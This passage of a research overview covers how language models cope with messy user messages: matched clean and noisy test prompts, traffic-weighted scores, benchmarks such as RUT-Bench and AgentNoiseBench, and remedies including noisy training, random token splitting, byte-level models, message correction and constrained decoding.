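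The next step is to write matched clean and messy prompts. A researcher can add mess to a clean task, as Kim and colleagues did in *RealSWE*, or start from a real messy message and write the clean version. The second approach keeps the mess natural, but someone has to work out what the user meant, perhaps from later turns. Both versions need the same marking rule. For prompts with missing information, the rule should also specify when a clarifying question counts as a good reply.

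Error rates should come from the same logs. If 9% of messages contain typos, and those messages average one typo per 12 words, the test should reproduce both figures. Putting typos into every prompt would measure performance on messages with typos rather than across all messages. Typos in numbers need a separate rate, because a changed digit does much more damage than a misspelled word.

People then have to check that the messy version still conveys the same task. A reviewer who sees only the messy version can write down what the user wants, and a second reviewer can compare that with the clean version. This check can change the result considerably, as the damaged prompts in the Harvard study show. Damaged prompts can stay in the test, but they should be classified as missing information.

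Each prompt also needs several runs, including repeated runs of the clean version to measure random variation. Repeated replies don't count as extra prompts. Kaur cites a safety test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic collected five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful behavior on four prompts. Nobody can calculate how often a user would receive a harmful reply without knowing how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

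The last step is to compare the paired results, either with McNemar's test or by repeatedly resampling whole tasks. Resampling single prompts would overstate the precision because versions of the same task aren't independent, and neither are messages from the same user.

A test can miss rare failures even when the model passes every prompt. If a model fails on none of 520 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57% at 95% confidence. For a service that receives a million similar messages a day, that would mean up to 5,700 failures daily.

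### A traffic-weighted score

A traffic-weighted score multiplies the accuracy on each message type by that type's share of traffic and adds the results. The figures in this example are invented:

| Message type | Share of traffic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 90 | 88 |
| Typos | 15% | 87 | 87 |
| Mixed languages | 5% | 80 | 85 |
| Fragments | 10% | 65 | 80 |
| Weighted score | 100% | 86.6 | 86.9 |

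For model A, the calculation is 0.70 × 90 + 0.15 × 87 + 0.05 × 80 + 0.10 × 65 = 86.55. A would score 2 points higher on a clean benchmark, but B does slightly better on this traffic. A simple average of the four types would give A 80.5 and B 85.0, which greatly exaggerates B's advantage because it treats fragments as a quarter of all messages.

The winner depends on each message type's share of traffic. If fragments fell below about 8% of traffic and clean messages took their place, A would lead again. The operator therefore has to estimate the fragment share to within about 2 percentage points.

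The overall difference is also too small for an ordinary test to detect. With 500 prompts of each type, and different prompts for each model, the margin of error on that difference would be nearly 3 points either way. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce the margin, but probably not to a third of a point. The same amount of data would clearly show the 15-point difference on fragments, so the report should give the score for each type alongside the total.

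The weighted score assumes that the tasks behind each message type are equally hard. People may send fragments mainly for easy requests, in which case a test built from matched prompts would overstate the failures. The weights also reflect only how often a type occurs, so a rare type that leads to dangerous medical advice needs its own limit on failures, whatever the total score.

### RUT-Bench

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, apply several of these ideas in RUT-Bench. It has 234 tasks in which an agent uses software tools to look up or change records, for example to book a room. Each task comes in seven versions, one with an ideal user and six with difficult ones, making 1,638 items. To succeed, the agent must make all the necessary tool calls in an allowed order and leave the records in the right state.

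The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by two of the 19 models, and the average for seven smaller ones.

| User behavior | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Seven smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 44.0 | 44.9 | 16.4 |
| Leaves out details | 24.8 | 28.6 | 7.3 |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 35.5 | 32.1 | 11.3 |
| Contradicts themselves | 40.2 | 35.5 | 11.6 |
| Adds irrelevant information | 38.5 | 37.6 | 12.0 |
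| Changes goals | 41.5 | 37.2 | 12.6 |
| Is impatient or hostile | 37.2 | 38.9 | 12.6 |
| Overall | 37.3 | 36.4 | 12.0 |

Leaving out details did the most harm to both models and to the smaller ones on average, which fits the results for coding requests. The test may exaggerate this loss because a language model wrote the user's messages in advance, so an agent that asks a sensible question probably gets no useful answer. The low scores with ideal users also reflect strict marking, since the most common failure was making tool calls in the wrong order.

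The seven behaviors have some basis in real traffic. GPT-5.4 sorted 1,000 WildChat conversations into the same categories and labeled 22.6% of them non-ideal. But the overall score weights all seven behaviors about equally, so non-ideal behavior accounts for roughly 86% of the score.

If the ideal versions instead counted for 77.4% of the score and the six others split the remaining 22.6% equally, GPT-5.4 would score 42.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 42.6, reversing their order. The six shares are not actually equal, since missing details were the most common problem, and people using booking tools may behave differently from WildChat's users. The two models' scores with ideal users differ by only two of the 234 tasks, so neither ranking is reliable.

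## What narrows the gap?

Training a model on varied, messy text usually helps, while rewriting messages before the model reads them helps in some tests and hurts in others. Both approaches mainly address surface noise, such as typos. If a message leaves out a detail that the context doesn't supply, the system has to look it up or ask the user.

### Amazon's comparison

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared the two approaches on customer-service messages at Amazon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first rated messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Customers' messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher for grammar, 14.5% higher for politeness and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary than their messages to chatbots. Clarity and informativeness did not differ significantly, so customers mainly changed their style.

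The researchers then trained Mistral 7B to pick a customer's intent from a fixed list. They trained it on about 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Claude also rewrote the training messages in two styles, terse and formal. In the terse style, a polite request for help planning a trip became "paris next month. flights hotels?" The table compares each change with training on the original messages alone.

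| Change | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on original, terse and formal messages together | +2.9% |
| Train on formal messages only | −1.8% |
| Train on terse messages only | −2.6% |
| Keep the original training and rewrite incoming messages | −1.9% |

Training on terse rewrites did not work best, possibly because the rewrites exaggerated how tersely customers write to chatbots. Real messages to chatbots scored about 5% lower for grammar than messages to people, while the terse rewrites scored 15.8% lower. The combined set was also larger than the others, so part of its gain may come from the extra examples rather than their variety.

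In the last row, Claude rewrote any incoming message that scored 2 or less for grammar, politeness or vocabulary. Zhang and Yu suspect that the rewriting removed subtle signs of what the customer wanted.

These are relative changes on private data, and the study doesn't give the underlying accuracy. If the original model was right 80% of the time, the best training would add 2.3 percentage points and rewriting would remove 1.5. The study also doesn't report how the retrained models handle the more careful messages that customers send to people.

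### Training on noisy and clean pairs

A more direct method is to train a model to treat a noisy prompt like its clean version. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CoIPO. Suppose a clean prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the right answer is "positive". CoIPO also uses a noisy version of that prompt and a clean prompt for an unrelated task. It attaches the answer "positive" to all three prompts and records the model's probabilities at each token of the answer.

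Training then minimises this quantity, added up over the answer's tokens:

KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ unrelated)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training therefore moves the noisy prompt's probabilities closer to those of its clean version and further from those of the unrelated prompt.

The table shows average accuracy on five classification tasks, for clean prompts and for prompts with typos added by DeepWordBug, a program originally built for adversarial attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning also used noisy prompts, but trained the model only to give the right answer.

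| Model | Original, clean | Original, typos | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean | Ordinary fine-tuning, typos | CoIPO, clean | CoIPO, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 55.1 | 43.4 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 67.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.3 | 72.1 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.0 | 74.6 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.2 | 71.9 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 84.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts removed nearly all of the drop in the Qwen models. CoIPO mostly raised their scores on both clean and misspelled prompts, and its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as model size increased. On misspelled prompts, the advantage was 5.9 points at 7B and 0.3 at 72B.

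The models had trained on similar tasks, which may partly explain their higher scores on clean input. On tasks outside the training data, Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 70.1% to 74.4% on school maths but fell from 35.6% to 32.8% on coding, while the two larger Qwen models improved on both.

CoIPO's training also included swapped words and irrelevant added sentences, but not mixed languages. The method depends on the clean and noisy prompts having the same right answer. If the noisy prompt is missing a condition, this training teaches the model to guess what was in the clean one, when it should perhaps ask the user.

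### Training agents with difficult users and faulty tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents cope with unclear users and unreliable tools by adding noise to existing agent tests. User noise includes ambiguous requests, contradictions, irrelevant details and changes of topic, but the benchmark has no category for typos. Tool noise includes failed calls and incomplete or false results. A run succeeds only if the agent reaches the right result and the noise causes no errors along the way.

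Noise reduced performance by a relative average of 20.8% across 24 models. GPT-5.2 completed 81% of a set of customer-service tasks without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Noise from typical users probably does less harm, because the researchers tuned theirs to do as much damage as possible to a strong model while keeping the tasks solvable.

That requirement may also explain why contradictions were the most harmful kind of user noise and ambiguity did relatively little harm, whereas in RUT-Bench missing details did the most harm.

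*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses similar noise to train agents. Its method, NoisyAgent, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model attempts each task 64 times, at first without noise. When its success rate with a type of noise comes within 5 points of its rate without noise, the program makes that noise harder and more frequent, up to half of all attempts. The program compares noisy attempts only with each other, so that a good attempt with a difficult user isn't rated poorly against an easy success.

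The table shows the percentage of retail tasks completed. Standard training is the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise.

| Model and training | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 46.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 49.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, standard training | 58.6 | 37.7 |
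| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 60.3 | 43.2 |

NoisyAgent did slightly better than standard training on clean tasks and clearly better on noisy ones, but most of the gap remained. Noise still lowered the larger model's score by 17 points, compared with 21 after standard training. The noisy tests come from *AgentNoiseBench*, which shares several authors and most of its noise categories with the training method, so the gains may be smaller with unfamiliar noise. The results also combine user and tool noise, so they don't show how much the training helps with messy user input.

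Too much noise in training can make a model worse at clean tasks. Qwen3-8B completed only 14.8% of clean food-delivery tasks when every training attempt was noisy, compared with 21.3% after training without noise and 22.3% with the gradual mixture. One drawback of gradual training is that it roughly doubled the length of the agent's replies on retail tasks, even with ideal users.

### Varying how words are split

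Misspelled words reach the model as unfamiliar tokens, so another approach is to train it on many ways of splitting the same word. A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time. *StochasTok* (2025) randomly breaks some tokens into smaller ones during training, so that "revolution" might become "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". In the paper, a normally trained model gave unrelated continuations of "The chef sighed and put the" when the words were split differently. The model trained with random splits usually continued with "dish on the table".

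*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on word puzzles, such as finding the option that ends in "o". After normal fine-tuning, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 94.0% of the puzzles with normal splits, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points with random ones. After fine-tuning with enough random splits, the drop was half a point or less, and some versions did better with random splits than with normal ones. Accuracy with normal splits stayed between 92.8% and 96.2%. The method adds no computation when people use the model, because the tokenizer then uses normal splits.

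The benefit is probably smaller for ordinary questions than for the puzzles, because the puzzles require a model to know the letters in a word. On six sets of general questions, random splits lowered a normally trained 8B Llama model's accuracy by only 2 to 7 points. Showing the model ten worked examples with random splits reduced most of these losses slightly.

These words were also all spelled correctly, so the results don't show how well the method handles typos. Other evidence suggests that a model can get better at reading oddly split text without getting better at handling typos. According to *Broken Tokens?*, models learn during instruction tuning to write fluently from oddly split text, which base versions can't do at all. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning did not make models more robust to typos. Random splitting also can't recover a changed number or a missing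 word, since it never changes the text.

### Models that read bytes

A model can read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. Each English letter takes one byte, so typing "frigde" for "fridge" changes only two of the six bytes. In a model that reads tokens, the same typo can change every token in the word.

The best evidence that processing text as bytes helps comes from *TokSuite*, which trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. The test questions included spelling errors, scanning errors and Turkish typed on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s". The byte-based model was substantially more robust than those with standard tokenizers, even though it learned from less text. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and a byte holds less text than a typical token, so the byte-based model saw about 100 gigabytes, compared with 471 for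 the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. All 14 models still struggled with unusual character styles and technical notation.

The main drawback of byte models is that they need more computing. *Bolmo* (2025) reports that byte sequences are on average at least four times as long as token sequences. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), byte models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but worse when both used the same amount of computing for training. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) also describes byte models as consistently behind in training efficiency and task performance. This disadvantage may shrink as models grow. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that greater size largely offsets the extra computing in ordinary models, which write text from left to right, but not in diffusion models,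 which fill in hidden parts of a text.

Newer designs read bytes but group them inside the model, so most of the computation runs on a shorter sequence. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict, and MrT5, described in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), drops redundant positions while processing the text. According to *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), the Byte Latent Transformer performs about as well as token-based models at 8 billion parameters.

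The leading models still use tokens almost exclusively, so most operators can't choose this remedy yet. Reading bytes also can't recover a mistyped number.

### Correcting the message first

An operator who can't retrain a model can still have it correct messages before answering them. Spelling checkers and self-repair mostly failed in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, but *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from separating correction from answering. GPT-4o writes an instruction for correcting questions, based on pairs of damaged and clean examples. The answering model uses this instruction to correct each new question, then answers the corrected version using a second instruction that GPT-4o wrote for the task.

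The method was tested mainly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, with six sets of maths problems. Its average accuracy on clean questions was 84.3%.

| Type of mess | No correction | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or scrambled letters | 77.5 | 82.2 |
| Sound-alike words | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 80.2 |
| Irrelevant details | 58.9 | 74.0 |

Newer models gained less from the method. On one set of 254 questions with wrong letters, it raised GPT-4o's score from 79.1% to 81.5% but lowered o3-mini's from 84.7% to 84.3%, a drop of one question.

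Keeping correction separate from answering seems to matter. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to correct the input and answer in a single step, it did worse than with no correction in four of six comparisons and better in only one. A dictionary-based spelling checker helped on two sets of questions but lowered accuracy on another from 89.2% to 86.4%.

The test was easier than real use in two ways. GPT-4o created the errors under instructions to keep each question understandable, and the method used a different correction instruction for each type of error, although an operator wouldn't know in advance which type a message contains. The method also used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens as answering directly. Mu and colleagues don't report how it affects clean questions, where a rewrite can only add mistakes. Like recaps and rewritten follow-ups, a rewrite also can't supply a fact the user never gave.

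### Restricting the answer

Some tests count an answer as wrong only because the model gives it in an unexpected form. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for multiple-choice questions. At each step of the reply, the program subtracts a penalty from the probability of every token except the allowed answers, such as A, B, C and D. It then adds up each token's results over all the steps and picks the token with the highest total.

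The researchers tested four small Llama and Gemma models. They describe the noise mainly as stray spaces, such as an extra one after "Answer:". On a test of common sense, this noise lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 62.1% to 34.3%. The constraint, together with a prompt that listed the allowed answers, raised it to 56.1%. On MMLU, Gemma 3 1B's accuracy with noise rose from 0% to 39.0%.

A score of 0% is far below what guessing would get, so Gemma was probably replying in a form the marking program couldn't read. The constraint fixes that problem, but there is little reason to expect it to help a model that has misunderstood a misspelled question. Yao and colleagues didn't test the constraint on clean questions. It also needs a short list of possible answers, so it can't be used for most of what people ask a chatbot.
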